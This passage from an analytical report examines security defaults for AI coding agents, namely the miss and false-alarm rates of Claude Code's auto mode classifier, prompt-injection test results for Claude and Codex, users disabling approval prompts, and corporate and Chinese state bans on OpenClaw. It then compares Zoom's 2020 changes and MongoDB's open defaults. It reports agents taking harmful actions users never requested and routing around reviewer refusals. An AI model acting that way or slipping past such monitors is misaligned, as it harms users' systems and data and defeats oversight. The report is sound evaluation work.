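- Of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7 percent.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful in the overeager way. The expected results are:

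- harmful actions missed: 5 × 0.17 = 0.85
- harmless actions stopped: 995 × 0.004 = 3.98

On average, the classifier would catch about four harmful actions, miss a little under one, and block about four harmless ones, so roughly half of its blocks would be mistakes. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 percent.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed, of 5 | Harmless actions stopped, of 995 |
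|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 |
| A person who catches 13.6 percent, like the testers | 4.3 | Not measured |
| The classifier's first stage alone | 0.3 | 85 |
| Both stages | 0.85 | 4 |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepted this because stopping 85 of every 1,000 actions would bring back much of the interruption that auto mode was meant to remove. Someone working on a live system might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage, because a false alarm usually requires only a retry, while a missed deletion may be permanent.

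The share of blocks that are mistakes depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. If only 5 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the classifier still catches about four, but its false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent means it also stops 40 harmless ones, so nine out of ten blocks are mistakes. This makes Anthropic's customer example of the payroll company Gusto hard to interpret. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at the same false-alarm rate, a session of 25 harmless actions has almost a 10 percent chance of including a block.

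The 17 percent figure is also imprecise because it represents about 9 misses out of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

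### Tests of the later version

Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent, of the dangerous commands from the 1,053-person experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 would have got past both. Adding a typical human reviewer behind auto mode's classifier would therefore have caught very little more.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

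Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Some of these attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement probably didn't come only from patching known examples.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test is weak evidence for the reviewer's effectiveness, however, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with all checks off, with an average attack success rate of only 0.09 percent.

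In the same test, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. The browser connection that Trajectory Labs built for the test lacked the protections in each company's product. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of artificial overeager actions and 99.3 percent of selected prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test cases, so their results don't show which reviewer is better.

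Anthropic first described auto mode as arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. By August it was calling auto mode safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. Both statements can be true, because a user who reliably catches more than about 90 percent of dangerous commands would still outperform auto mode's classifier. The experiment suggests that such users are rare, but Anthropic still recommends manually reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

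### When users switch the protection off

Claude Code's old default required approval before every command, yet a quarter of sessions started with the prompts off. A critic of safe defaults could cite this as proof that they don't last. If a strict default leads people to turn off all protection, they may be worse off than with a weaker one they would have kept.

The figure somewhat overstates the problem, because Anthropic tells users to bypass permissions only inside containers or virtual machines, and those who follow this advice have replaced approval prompts with isolation. The other three quarters of sessions started with some kind of check, although broad allow rules had made many of those checks much weaker.

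Supporters of sandboxes reply that the problem is constant prompts, not safe defaults in general. A sandbox interrupts people much less, as the 84 percent fall in prompts indicates. But Codex has its sandbox on by default, and Trębacz and colleagues still describe frustrated users switching to full access. They don't say how many users do this, but their sample suggests why. If 7.2 percent of actions need approval, a task of 500 actions stops 36 times. An agent left to work overnight may stop at its first request for network access.

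Automatic review handles many of the remaining interruptions. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. The agent found another way forward after 4 of the 7 refusals and stopped for the user after the other 3. Combining the reviewer with the sandbox makes the sandbox easier to tolerate and keeps most actions from depending on a reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes. On the published evidence, this combination looks better than either control alone, but neither product uses it by default.

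It also helps to let users turn off approval prompts while keeping the sandbox. Codex has a setting that does this for all prompts, so an impatient user doesn't need the flag that removes both. Claude Code has an option to run sandboxed commands without asking, but users have to turn the sandbox on first. Someone who uses the bypass flag on an ordinary computer without doing so has neither prompts nor a sandbox.

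When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who had never chosen a mode got it in new sessions. Those who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

Employers can make these protections compulsory. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, with automatic review on and network access limited to expected destinations. It also gives long-running agents such as OpenClaw separate identities and monitors what they do. Claude Code administrators can disable bypass mode for a whole organisation. A developer working alone has no administrator to enforce these controls and can remove them all with a single flag.

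## Bans on OpenClaw by companies and by the Chinese state

Employers had much less control over OpenClaw in early 2026 than they have over Claude Code. Employees installed OpenClaw themselves, often on their own computers, and it left no central log of what it had read or sent (Balilti, 2026, *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*). Some employers banned it, and in March the Chinese authorities told parts of the state to do the same.

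### Company bans

The clearest examples come from South Korea, where the internet company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun (Karrot) told staff in early February 2026 that they could not freely use OpenClaw at work. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes Kakao as saying that it restricted the software on its internal network and work devices to protect its "information assets". Naver and Danggeun reportedly blocked access. The notices also went to developers, who had the best case for an exception. These were the first bans on a specific AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

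Meta also banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). This entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than Kakao's own statement.

### Advice to block or isolate

Gartner, a research company that advises corporate technology departments, called OpenClaw's risk "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reported that Gartner urged administrators to get rid of the software just as several cloud companies began selling hosted versions. By May Gartner was offering a Chinese-language webinar, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), that covered how to use OpenClaw safely. The webinar's description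 mentions employees' increasingly pressing demand for OpenClaw.

On 19 February, Microsoft's security researchers published more detailed advice, telling organisations to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials and not to run it on an ordinary personal or work computer (Microsoft, 2026). For organisations that have to evaluate it, they recommend using a separate physical or virtual machine, giving the agent its own accounts with few permissions, and letting it access only non-sensitive data. They also recommend checking the agent's saved instructions regularly, because an attacker who alters them can keep steering the agent in later sessions. They add that the right decision for most organisations may be not to deploy it.

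In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, who runs internal security at the security company Sophos, similarly recommends either blocking OpenClaw or confining it to a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. McKerchar concedes that even experienced organisations will struggle to make it safe and still get useful work out of it. For example, an agent without access to sensitive data can't search a real mailbox for an invoice.

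The Dutch data protection authority issued a warning about experimental assistants such as OpenClaw on 12 February, and the government repeated its advice to parliament on 29 April. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), State Secretary Aerdts asks people to be very cautious with these assistants and to keep them off systems that hold private or confidential data. This recommendation leaves room for experiments on other systems. Dutch public bodies, however, must complete an impact assessment before they use any generative AI. A 2025 survey of Dutch government found no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants.

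### How an employer enforces a ban

Security teams can search work computers for OpenClaw. Microsoft published ready-made searches for running processes with "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" in their names or commands, and for commands that install skills from ClawHub. Sophos searched its customers' systems for installations and added a detection rule that flags OpenClaw as potentially unwanted software. McKerchar thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls can enforce a block this way, although a search by name would miss a renamed copy.

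Employees' own computers are a bigger gap. In a scenario Balilti describes, an employee runs the agent on a personal laptop, connects it to the company's Slack, and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack and replies through WhatsApp, without using a work device or the office network. Kakao's notice, as worded, would not have covered this.

To enforce a ban on OpenClaw, a company has to control accounts as well as machines. Administrators can require approval before any outside program connects to Slack or company email, and can cancel connections that employees have already made. Microsoft and Balilti both recommend this. These controls work less well when the agent logs in through a browser with the employee's saved password, because that looks like an ordinary login to the service.

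### China's restrictions on state bodies

China's industry ministry warned about OpenClaw in February but did not ban it. The ministry urged organisations to check whether their installations were exposed and to use strong authentication, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*.

The authorities went further in March. They sent notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices for security reasons (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 11 March 2026). Several of these organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal, so enforcement relied at least partly on self-reporting. The Star's fuller version of the report, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw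 AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), adds that for some employees the ban included personal phones on the company network.

These details come from anonymous people describing private notices. The notices seem to have ranged from a warning to a prohibition, depending on the organisation, though many headlines called the measure a ban. The ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

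Some officials were using a similar tool with approval. Shenzhen Government Online reports that officials in the city's Futian district use an AI assistant informally called "Government Lobster". ("Lobster" is the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw.) It runs on the government's external network under existing cloud security, and departments across the country have approached the supplier about similar products. The central notices concerned software that people installed on office computers, so a centrally managed assistant may not have conflicted with them.

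### Local subsidies in the same weeks

While the central authorities were warning state bodies about OpenClaw, local governments were offering businesses subsidies to adopt it. Six districts published draft subsidy packages within a week, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026). Shenzhen's Longgang district was first, on 7 March. The largest packages offered up to 20 million yuan per recipient. Beijing and Shanghai offered nothing specific to OpenClaw.

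Longgang District Government's draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* encourages "lobster service zones" that install OpenClaw for free. It offers up to 2 million yuan for work such as contributing important code or publishing skills useful to local industries. Companies that buy or build OpenClaw agents could recover up to 40 percent of the cost, up to 2 million yuan a year. Other places competed with similar offers. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, and that Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district set up a 50 million yuan fund and offered 100 living spaces. Wuxi's high-tech zone gave some attention to risk and proposed an AI compliance centre.

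These policies conflict only in part, because the restrictions protect state data and most of the subsidies are for private business. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* concludes that the central government had no unified policy and was tacitly allowing local experiments. The policies do overlap in Longgang, where the draft also offers awards of up to 1 million yuan for model OpenClaw projects in fields that include "smart government". A private company that takes a subsidy can also lose its customers' data to a hijacked agent, a risk that the notices to state bodies don't address. All the Longgang amounts are limits in a draft for public comment, so they don't show what the district has paid.

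The warnings did not visibly reduce public interest. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Friday in March nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. People also queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on 11 March, the day news of the restrictions came out.

### What the 22 percent figure measures

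The most widely repeated figure on workplace use of OpenClaw comes from Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling AI agents. In late January, after less than a week of analysis, it found employees using OpenClaw at 22 percent of its customers. This is the share of customers, which can be very different from the share of employees using the software.

Suppose Token Security had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each. If one employee at each of 22 customers used OpenClaw, 22 percent of customers would have a user, but only 0.022 percent of all employees (22 of 100,000) would be using it.

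The share of customers also depends on how large they are. If every employee independently had a 1 in 4,000 chance of using OpenClaw, the chance of finding at least one user would be:

- at a company of 1,000 people: 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^1,000, or about 22 percent
- at a company of 10,000 people: 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^10,000, or about 92 percent

Even if only a small share of employees use OpenClaw, the problem can be serious, since one agent connected to the company's Slack may be enough to leak its plans. But the figure predates the February bans, so it shows that employees started using the software before many employers had decided what to do about it, not that they were defying the bans.

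### Use after the bans

OpenClaw kept growing after the Korean bans and the official warnings, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea*. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that by 19 April the project was claiming more than three million users worldwide. Most of those users probably didn't work for an organization that had banned it, so the total is weak evidence of whether staff at Kakao or a Chinese bank obeyed the bans.

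Evidence from inside companies is mostly indirect. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* reported in February that OpenClaw was spreading from personal use into corporate networks. A post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that a banned tool may well be back within days. It draws on data about workplace software in general, from thousands of businesses up to April 2026, supplied by the compliance company Vanta. The data come from companies' login systems, which would not detect an agent on a home computer using an employee's own session.

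In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82 percent of organisations had found AI agents they did not know about, and 65 percent reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. Both figures are shares of organisations, so an organisation with one forgotten test agent counts as much as one with a thousand hidden assistants. Executives seem more confident than these results justify. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) surveyed 292 executives, and 90 percent were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools people used.

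Personal accounts help explain the mismatch. Akamai reports that nearly half of workplace AI interactions go through them, where the employer can't see what happens to the data. By October people were calling the practice "bring your own agent". ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article, describes employees connecting personal assistants to company systems, often without approval, through app permissions, saved passwords and access keys. An assistant running on an employee's computer can also read any files and emails the employee can open there.

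Most of these figures come from companies that sell monitoring or access controls and so have a reason to present bans as ineffective. A good test would compare use at the same company before and after a ban, and none of the figures comes from such a comparison.

According to Enterprise DNA, Samsung Electronics banned AI tools in 2023 after an accidental data leak and later reversed the ban. Its staff now have access to Claude Code. The reversal suggests that a ban can be a temporary measure until an employer finds a product it trusts, but it doesn't show how many employees secretly used chatbots in the meantime.

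### The case for a ban and the case against

Banning OpenClaw quickly mattered in February, when its maintainers were still working through vulnerability reports. A company that banned OpenClaw early that month and enforced the ban did not have to follow the hundreds of advisories published by mid-April or update every copy.

A ban also makes sense for data such as customers' financial histories, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed after a leak. Because prompt injection has no complete fix, a bank may reasonably refuse to let an agent read both customer records and outside email, however well the rest of the software works.

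The drawbacks of a ban are harder to see. Employees who use the tool secretly are less likely to ask for help with its settings or report problems. Those who obey lose whatever time it would have saved them, and their employer gains no experience with agents it may later need. Asia Business Daily presented this view alongside its report of the Korean bans, with the comment "We need to build and test as much as we can".

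An employer can reduce these drawbacks by offering an approved tool. McKerchar warns that refusing new technology without offering alternatives often leads people to ignore the policy, and recommends a list of safe tools and a supervised way to try new ones. Naver seems to have done something like this. It banned OpenClaw and, according to Anthropic, later gave Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation.

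An approved tool won't satisfy everyone. Claude Code is mainly for programming, so an employee who wants an assistant to manage her messages may not find it useful. Some people like OpenClaw because it is so permissive. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Fortune (2026).

### When controls carry less risk than a ban

The choice between a ban and controlled use depends partly on how many people would ignore the ban. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

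Suppose N employees want to use an agent, and each one who does so without controls causes an expected loss of r dollars a year. A ban stops most of them, but a share s continues in secret. If the company instead allows everyone to use the agent with controls, a share c of the original risk per user remains. The expected losses are:

- with a ban: s × N × r
- with controls: c × N × r

Controls carry less risk than a ban only if c is smaller than s. With 100 would-be users, a loss of $1,000 each and s = 20 percent, the ban leaves an expected loss of $20,000. Controls must remove more than 80 percent of the risk to do better. Removing 90 percent leaves $10,000, and removing 70 percent leaves $30,000.

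This assumes that everyone accepts the controls, which is optimistic given how many Claude Code users turned off its prompts. If a share e of users avoids the controls and keeps the full risk, the condition becomes e + (1 − e) × c < s. The last column of the table assumes that e is 5 percent.

| Share who ignore a ban | Risk per user that controls must remove | The same, if 5% escape the controls |
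|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 95% | No controls can beat the ban |
| 10% | over 90% | over 94.7% |
| 20% | over 80% | over 84.2% |
| 50% | over 50% | over 52.6% |

On risk alone, it is therefore very hard for another policy to improve on a ban unless many staff ignore it, and easy if half of them do. Token Security's 22 percent is close to the 20 percent in the example, but it is not an estimate of s, and the other surveys don't provide one either. An employer would have to measure s for itself, which is difficult because the people it most needs to count have a reason to hide their use.

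The calculation also leaves out the benefits. In the example with controls that remove 70 percent of the risk, allowing the agent costs $10,000 more in expected losses than banning it, but 80 more people get to use it. If each of them gains the company more than $125 a year, the benefits exceed the added losses. Allowing the agent may also attract people who would not have installed it otherwise. If the number of users doubles, the controls must remove more than 90 percent of the risk per user to bring expected losses below those under the ban.

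Finally, the illustration treats all users as equally risky. The people who ignore a ban might be engineers with access to important systems, in which case 20 percent of the users could account for well over 20 percent of the risk. They might also know how to set up a sandbox, which would reduce the risk. An employer that knows which staff handle sensitive data can do better than a single rule, for example by banning the agent in payroll and allowing it with controls in marketing.

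### Microsoft's ClawPilot and OpenClaw Enterprise

In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the security risk of OpenClaw to that of a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment built on OpenClaw, with its own staff under the name Project Lobster.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because Microsoft's February advice already allowed organisations to evaluate OpenClaw in isolation, and a company that builds its own version can choose the defaults. But the change suggests that Microsoft considered the risks manageable, or at least the demand too large to ignore.

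OpenClaw's makers also responded to the bans. On 29 September they announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a free, open-source system for managing many agents from one place. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and that organisations say they need stronger common standards for security and governance before they can adopt agents fully. Lin gives no figures for this, and the claim helps to justify the new product, though a maker has little reason to exaggerate how many customers refuse its software.

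The enterprise system drops the original assumption that each gateway has one trusted operator. It supports separate groups of users, keeps trusted and untrusted work apart, and combines sandboxes with fine-grained permissions and reviews by a language model. It keeps records that an employer can audit. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which has developed it further with NVIDIA and the software company Red Hat.

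At the launch, Lin considered it ready for internal trials and expected version 1.0 by the end of the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were already testing it. OpenAI gives its OpenClaw agents full access to its codebases, although Microsoft advises giving such agents access only to non-sensitive data. One of OpenAI's agents, Androidclaw, can trace a fault in an app, write a fix and merge it into the code. OpenAI's engineers clearly find this useful, but a hijacked agent with the same access could do a lot of damage.

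The bans helped bring about a product with stronger boundaries, as Anderson's theory would predict when large customers refuse to buy. The product mainly benefits organisations with staff to run it. Most individuals would instead install OpenClaw 2.0, whose sandbox is still off by default.

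## Zoom's bans and changed defaults in 2020

OpenClaw's makers responded to the bans with a separate product for organisations. The video-meeting company Zoom also faced bans in spring 2020, but within days it changed the settings of the product that ordinary people were already using.

In December 2019 Zoom had at most about 10 million meeting participants a day. By March 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, it had more than 200 million, according to Zoom's 1 April message to users. Someone who joined three meetings in a day may be counted three times. The newcomers included more than 90,000 schools. Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, wrote in the message that the company had built its product mainly for large institutions with full IT support. An IT department can choose stricter settings for all its users, but a teacher who signed up by herself in March probably kept Zoom's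 defaults.

### Meetings that a number could open

Every Zoom meeting had an identifier of 9 to 11 digits. The host could add a password, or a waiting room that held guests until the host admitted them. Without either, anyone with the number could join. Strangers joined other people's meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice that became known as zoombombing.

An intruder could find a meeting's number in a public post or guess it. *Zoom-Zoom* (Chailytko, 2020) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point generated 1,000 random meeting numbers and found that about 4 percent belonged to real meetings. Software could do the guessing because Zoom's web page showed whether a number was valid.

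Check Point reported this in July 2019. Zoom stopped the page from revealing valid numbers, blocked devices that guessed repeatedly, and added passwords by default to newly scheduled meetings. For meetings already scheduled, Zoom only emailed users instructions for adding a password.

Zoom had a safer default before the pandemic, but many meetings still had no password. On 2 April 2020, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that members of a Kansas City security group had built a tool that, in less than a day, found nearly 2,400 upcoming or recurring meetings without passwords. Some of these meetings belonged to major banks and government contractors. Zoom replied that passwords had been on by default for new meetings since late 2019 unless an administrator had opted out, and said it was investigating whether some users without an administrator had missed the change. On 5 April, Yuan told CNN that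 "we should have enforced some passwords", according to SJCC Times' *Zoom beefs up basic plan security in attempt to prevent ‘Zoombombing’* (2020).

### False claims about encryption

Zoom also had a problem that users could not fix by changing their settings. Since at least 2016, it had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. ITPro's *Elon Musk's SpaceX bans Zoom over security fears* reports that Zoom admitted end-to-end encryption was "currently not possible" for its video meetings. Zoom had to build the feature and later began offering it to all users, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent*.

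Zoom's own access to meetings is a stronger reason for a ban than the risk of intruders. A password would keep intruders out, but a company worried about Zoom's access could only hold its confidential calls elsewhere.

### The sequence of events

| Date (2020) | Bans and official action | Changes at Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | SpaceX bans Zoom | |
| 30 March | The FBI's Boston office issues a warning | |
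| 31 March | | Waiting rooms on by default for schools |
| 1 April | | 90-day halt on features unrelated to privacy, safety or security |
| 3 April | New York City bans Zoom in its schools | Email announces new defaults |
| 5 April | | Passwords and waiting rooms on by default |
| By 23 April | Several large companies ban or restrict Zoom | |
| 6 May | New York City lifts its ban | Special version for the city's schools |
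| 7 May | Agreement with New York's attorney general | |
| 9 May | | Free accounts must use a password |
| 9 November | FTC announces its settlement | |

SpaceX banned Zoom over privacy concerns and told its staff to use email, text or phone instead. Mike Brown, who reported the company's memo for the news site Inverse, writes that NASA also prohibited Zoom. An FBI office advised people not to make meetings public or share links widely, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX bans Zoom over privacy concerns*.

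New York's ban affected far more people, because the city had just moved over a million students to remote learning. Chalkbeat's *NYC forbids schools from using Zoom for remote learning* (2020) reports that the city cited security and privacy problems in a memo and told schools to switch to Microsoft Teams "as soon as possible". The city also said in the memo that it might approve Zoom later.

New York City's ban on Zoom disrupted teaching immediately. Within 48 hours the city softened the order and let schools move off Zoom gradually, but by then many principals had told teachers to stop using it at once. Chalkbeat's *As NYC bans Zoom for online learning, some schools pause live instruction* (2020) describes a biology teacher whose students had an exam in five weeks. She had learned to keep disruptive students out of her Zoom lessons, but when she tried Teams, she struggled to work out how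 to block anyone. A middle school in Brooklyn kept using Zoom, including for a virtual cafeteria where students ate together.

The city lifted the ban after Zoom agreed to make a version for city schools, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC allows Zoom (once again) for remote learning*. Teachers and students had to log in with education department accounts. Only hosts could share their screens, students could not invite others, and nobody could rejoin after a host removed them.

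The attorney general's agreement came a day later and committed Zoom to giving hosts a password or waiting room by default, even on free accounts. Zoom had already done much of this, but the agreement made it harder to undo. Zoom's spokesperson told Michigan Public (2020) that the agreement recognised work the company had completed, including switching on existing security features.

The FTC's settlement covered the encryption claims and a program that Zoom had secretly installed on Macs in 2018. The program bypassed a warning box in Apple's Safari browser, so meetings opened with one fewer click. It stayed on the computer even after users deleted Zoom, and it could reinstall the app. The settlement did not cover meetings that lacked passwords.

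Zoom had to set up a security programme and check its software updates for flaws. Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020) notes that the company also had to accept independent assessments for 20 years but paid nothing. The commissioners split 3–2 along party lines, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2020). In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra accused Zoom of exploiting the public's trust. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that the terms neither compensated users nor addressed Zoom's privacy failings.

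### What the bans contributed

New York's ban probably did not cause the new defaults. Zoom announced them in an email sent at 3:25 p.m. New York time on 3 April, which Crépin-Leblond (2020) forwarded to a mailing list in *Zoom Meetings Security Enhancements*. Chalkbeat obtained the city's memo that night. Zoom had already turned on waiting rooms by default for schools on 31 March, two days earlier than planned, according to the email reproduced in *Zoom Passwords & Waiting Rooms Turned On*. The ban could have prompted these steps only if Zoom had learned from the city's review that a ban was coming.

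Most of the company bans don't explain Zoom's changes any better. *Zoom backlash intensifies as companies from Daimler to BofA institute bans* (Wu, Savov and Nguyen, 2020) lists Daimler, Ericsson, NXP and Bank of America, but it appeared more than two weeks after the defaults had changed. SpaceX banned Zoom before the halt on new features, but its memo was internal and became news only on the day the halt began.

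Press coverage fits the dates better. In his 1 April message, Yuan credited journalists and security researchers with finding problems, and Crépin-Leblond remarked on the amount of press in the previous 48 hours. New York's attorney general had also opened an investigation in March, and Axios' *Zoom to step up user privacy, security following state probe* (2020) describes the company as keen to placate lawmakers and regulators.

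Large customers had influence too. Within a week of the halt, Zoom (2020) had recruited security chiefs from HSBC, NTT Data and other companies to an advisory council. Users sued over privacy and security, and a judge eventually approved an $85 million settlement, according to MLex's *Zoom's $85 million settlement wins final approval from US judge*. Most of these pressures built up within a few weeks, so the dates can rule out some explanations but can't show how much each remaining one mattered.

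The bans seem to have kept pressure on Zoom after its first changes. Its shares fell by as much as 14.5 percent on the morning of 6 April. *Zoom stock down after schools and businesses banned the meeting app* (Morris, 2020) attributes the fall to security concerns that had led several organisations to ban or discourage Zoom's use. In Anderson's terms, the bans made Zoom bear more of the cost of its weak security. The same day, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, complained that Zoom was not cooperating, according to Jewish Journal. A month later the city had its own version of Zoom, and officials said the company had improved its encryption, given hosts more control over who could enter, and hosted data in the United States instead of overseas.

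The special version is the clearest result of a ban, since Zoom built it for a customer that had stopped using the product. In *Attorney General James Secures New Protections, Security Safeguards for All Zoom Users*, the blogger Dissent (2020) thought that being banned motivated Zoom but that the company deserved credit for its speed, which seems fair. New York could negotiate with one company that could meet its conditions, whereas an employer that banned OpenClaw in February 2026 faced a volunteer project and had no contract to bargain over.

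### Whether fewer strangers got in

It is much harder to tell whether the new defaults reduced intrusions. A second scan with the Kansas City tool would have been a good test, because its makers said only a password defeated it, but nobody seems to have published one.

The closest thing to a measurement is a count of public calls for attacks. Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Zoombombing*, searched Twitter and the anonymous message board 4chan for links to meetings on ten services, including Zoom, between January and July 2020. They read the posts and found 123 threads and 95 tweets that invited others to disrupt a meeting. Such posts barely existed before the lockdowns and declined in June. The researchers suggest that school holidays may explain the decline, since most targets were classes.

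They also concluded that insiders, mostly students, had posted 70 percent of the calls on 4chan and 82 percent of those on Twitter. A password doesn't keep intruders out if a student shares it. A waiting room helps more, but in eight threads and eight tweets the poster told intruders what name to use so that the teacher would let them in.

These percentages may be too high for the period after the defaults changed. The researchers treated a password in a post as proof of an insider, but a Zoom link could contain the password, so anyone who copied such a link from a public page would look like an insider. On Twitter, 64 of the 95 calls included a password, but only 19 (20 percent) used an insider's language, such as "our class". The evidence from 4chan is stronger, because 58 of the 123 threads (47 percent) used such language.

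The study also leaves out people who guessed a meeting number and joined alone, the intruders a password stops best. If the April defaults had stopped all of them, insiders would have made up a larger share of the remaining intruders, so the findings are consistent with passwords having worked well against strangers.

Attacks continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported in May that racist and antisemitic abuse had cut short Oklahoma City University's virtual graduation, although the university had taken security measures. Ling and colleagues recommend giving each participant a personal link that only one person can use at a time. Zoom replied in Help Net Security's *Most zoombombing incidents are inside jobs* that it offered such links, but only when the host turned on registration. The best protection against insiders was therefore still opt-in.

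### Changing everyone's settings at once

Zoom could act in days because every meeting ran through its own service. In April 2020 it added passwords to meetings that people had already scheduled. It had the same control in 2019, when it left passwords to users, so central control made a quick fix possible but did not guarantee one.

The change also caused little trouble for most users. Guests who clicked a link noticed no difference, and only those who typed in the meeting number had to enter a password. This made the default less disruptive than Claude Code's constant approval prompts, but it also meant that people could still get in with a leaked link.

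Zoom imposed the new settings on only some accounts. *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report* (Calderon-Serrano, 2020) reproduces an update from 15 April that lists free accounts, paid accounts with a single user, and schools as the affected accounts. Larger organisations could decide for themselves. The University at Buffalo, for example, turned on passwords by default for its meetings in April, according to its *Passcodes or Waiting Rooms required for all Zoom meetings* (2020). From 9 May, hosts with free accounts had to use a password, while paying customers still had a choice, as Take Control Books explains.

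At the end of the 90 days, Zoom (2020) reported that it had released over 100 features for privacy, safety or security and had hired outside firms to test its platform. Its promised report on requests for users' data was not ready.

Zoom then planned to require a password or waiting room for every meeting. Chapman University's *New Requirements for Zoom Meetings Update* (2020) reports that Zoom postponed the rule to 27 September. Umeå University told its staff that Zoom then cancelled it because of customers' feedback. Large customers had helped Zoom improve its security in April, but by September customers were also resisting a stricter rule.

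Even so, Zoom could change the settings of millions of people without asking them to install anything, whereas the makers of OpenClaw and MongoDB have to wait for each owner to update.

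## MongoDB databases left open to the internet

MongoDB is a free database program that companies can run on their own servers, usually to store data for a website or an app. Early versions required no password and accepted connections from any address, and tens of thousands of copies ended up on the public internet.

### Two defaults that combined

Anyone who could connect to a MongoDB server with default settings could read, change or delete everything in it. The server also listened on every network interface by default. In an early request in MongoDB's bug tracker, someone called this "a little bit danger default setting" because it let in anyone in the world.

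Both choices suited developers starting on a laptop, who could install MongoDB and store their first records within minutes without creating an account. A colleague's computer or a second database server could connect without extra setup, and a home router or office firewall usually kept outsiders away. MongoDB relied on that barrier, and its security manual advised owners to run the database in a "trusted environment" where network filters block unknown machines.

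A rented cloud server often has a public address and no such barrier. A developer who repeated the same installation steps there got a database open to everyone. It was also easy to find, because MongoDB uses port 27017 by default.

Either default would have done much less harm without the other. Requiring a password would have stopped strangers who connected, and listening only on a loopback address would have prevented them from connecting.

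### How the network default changed

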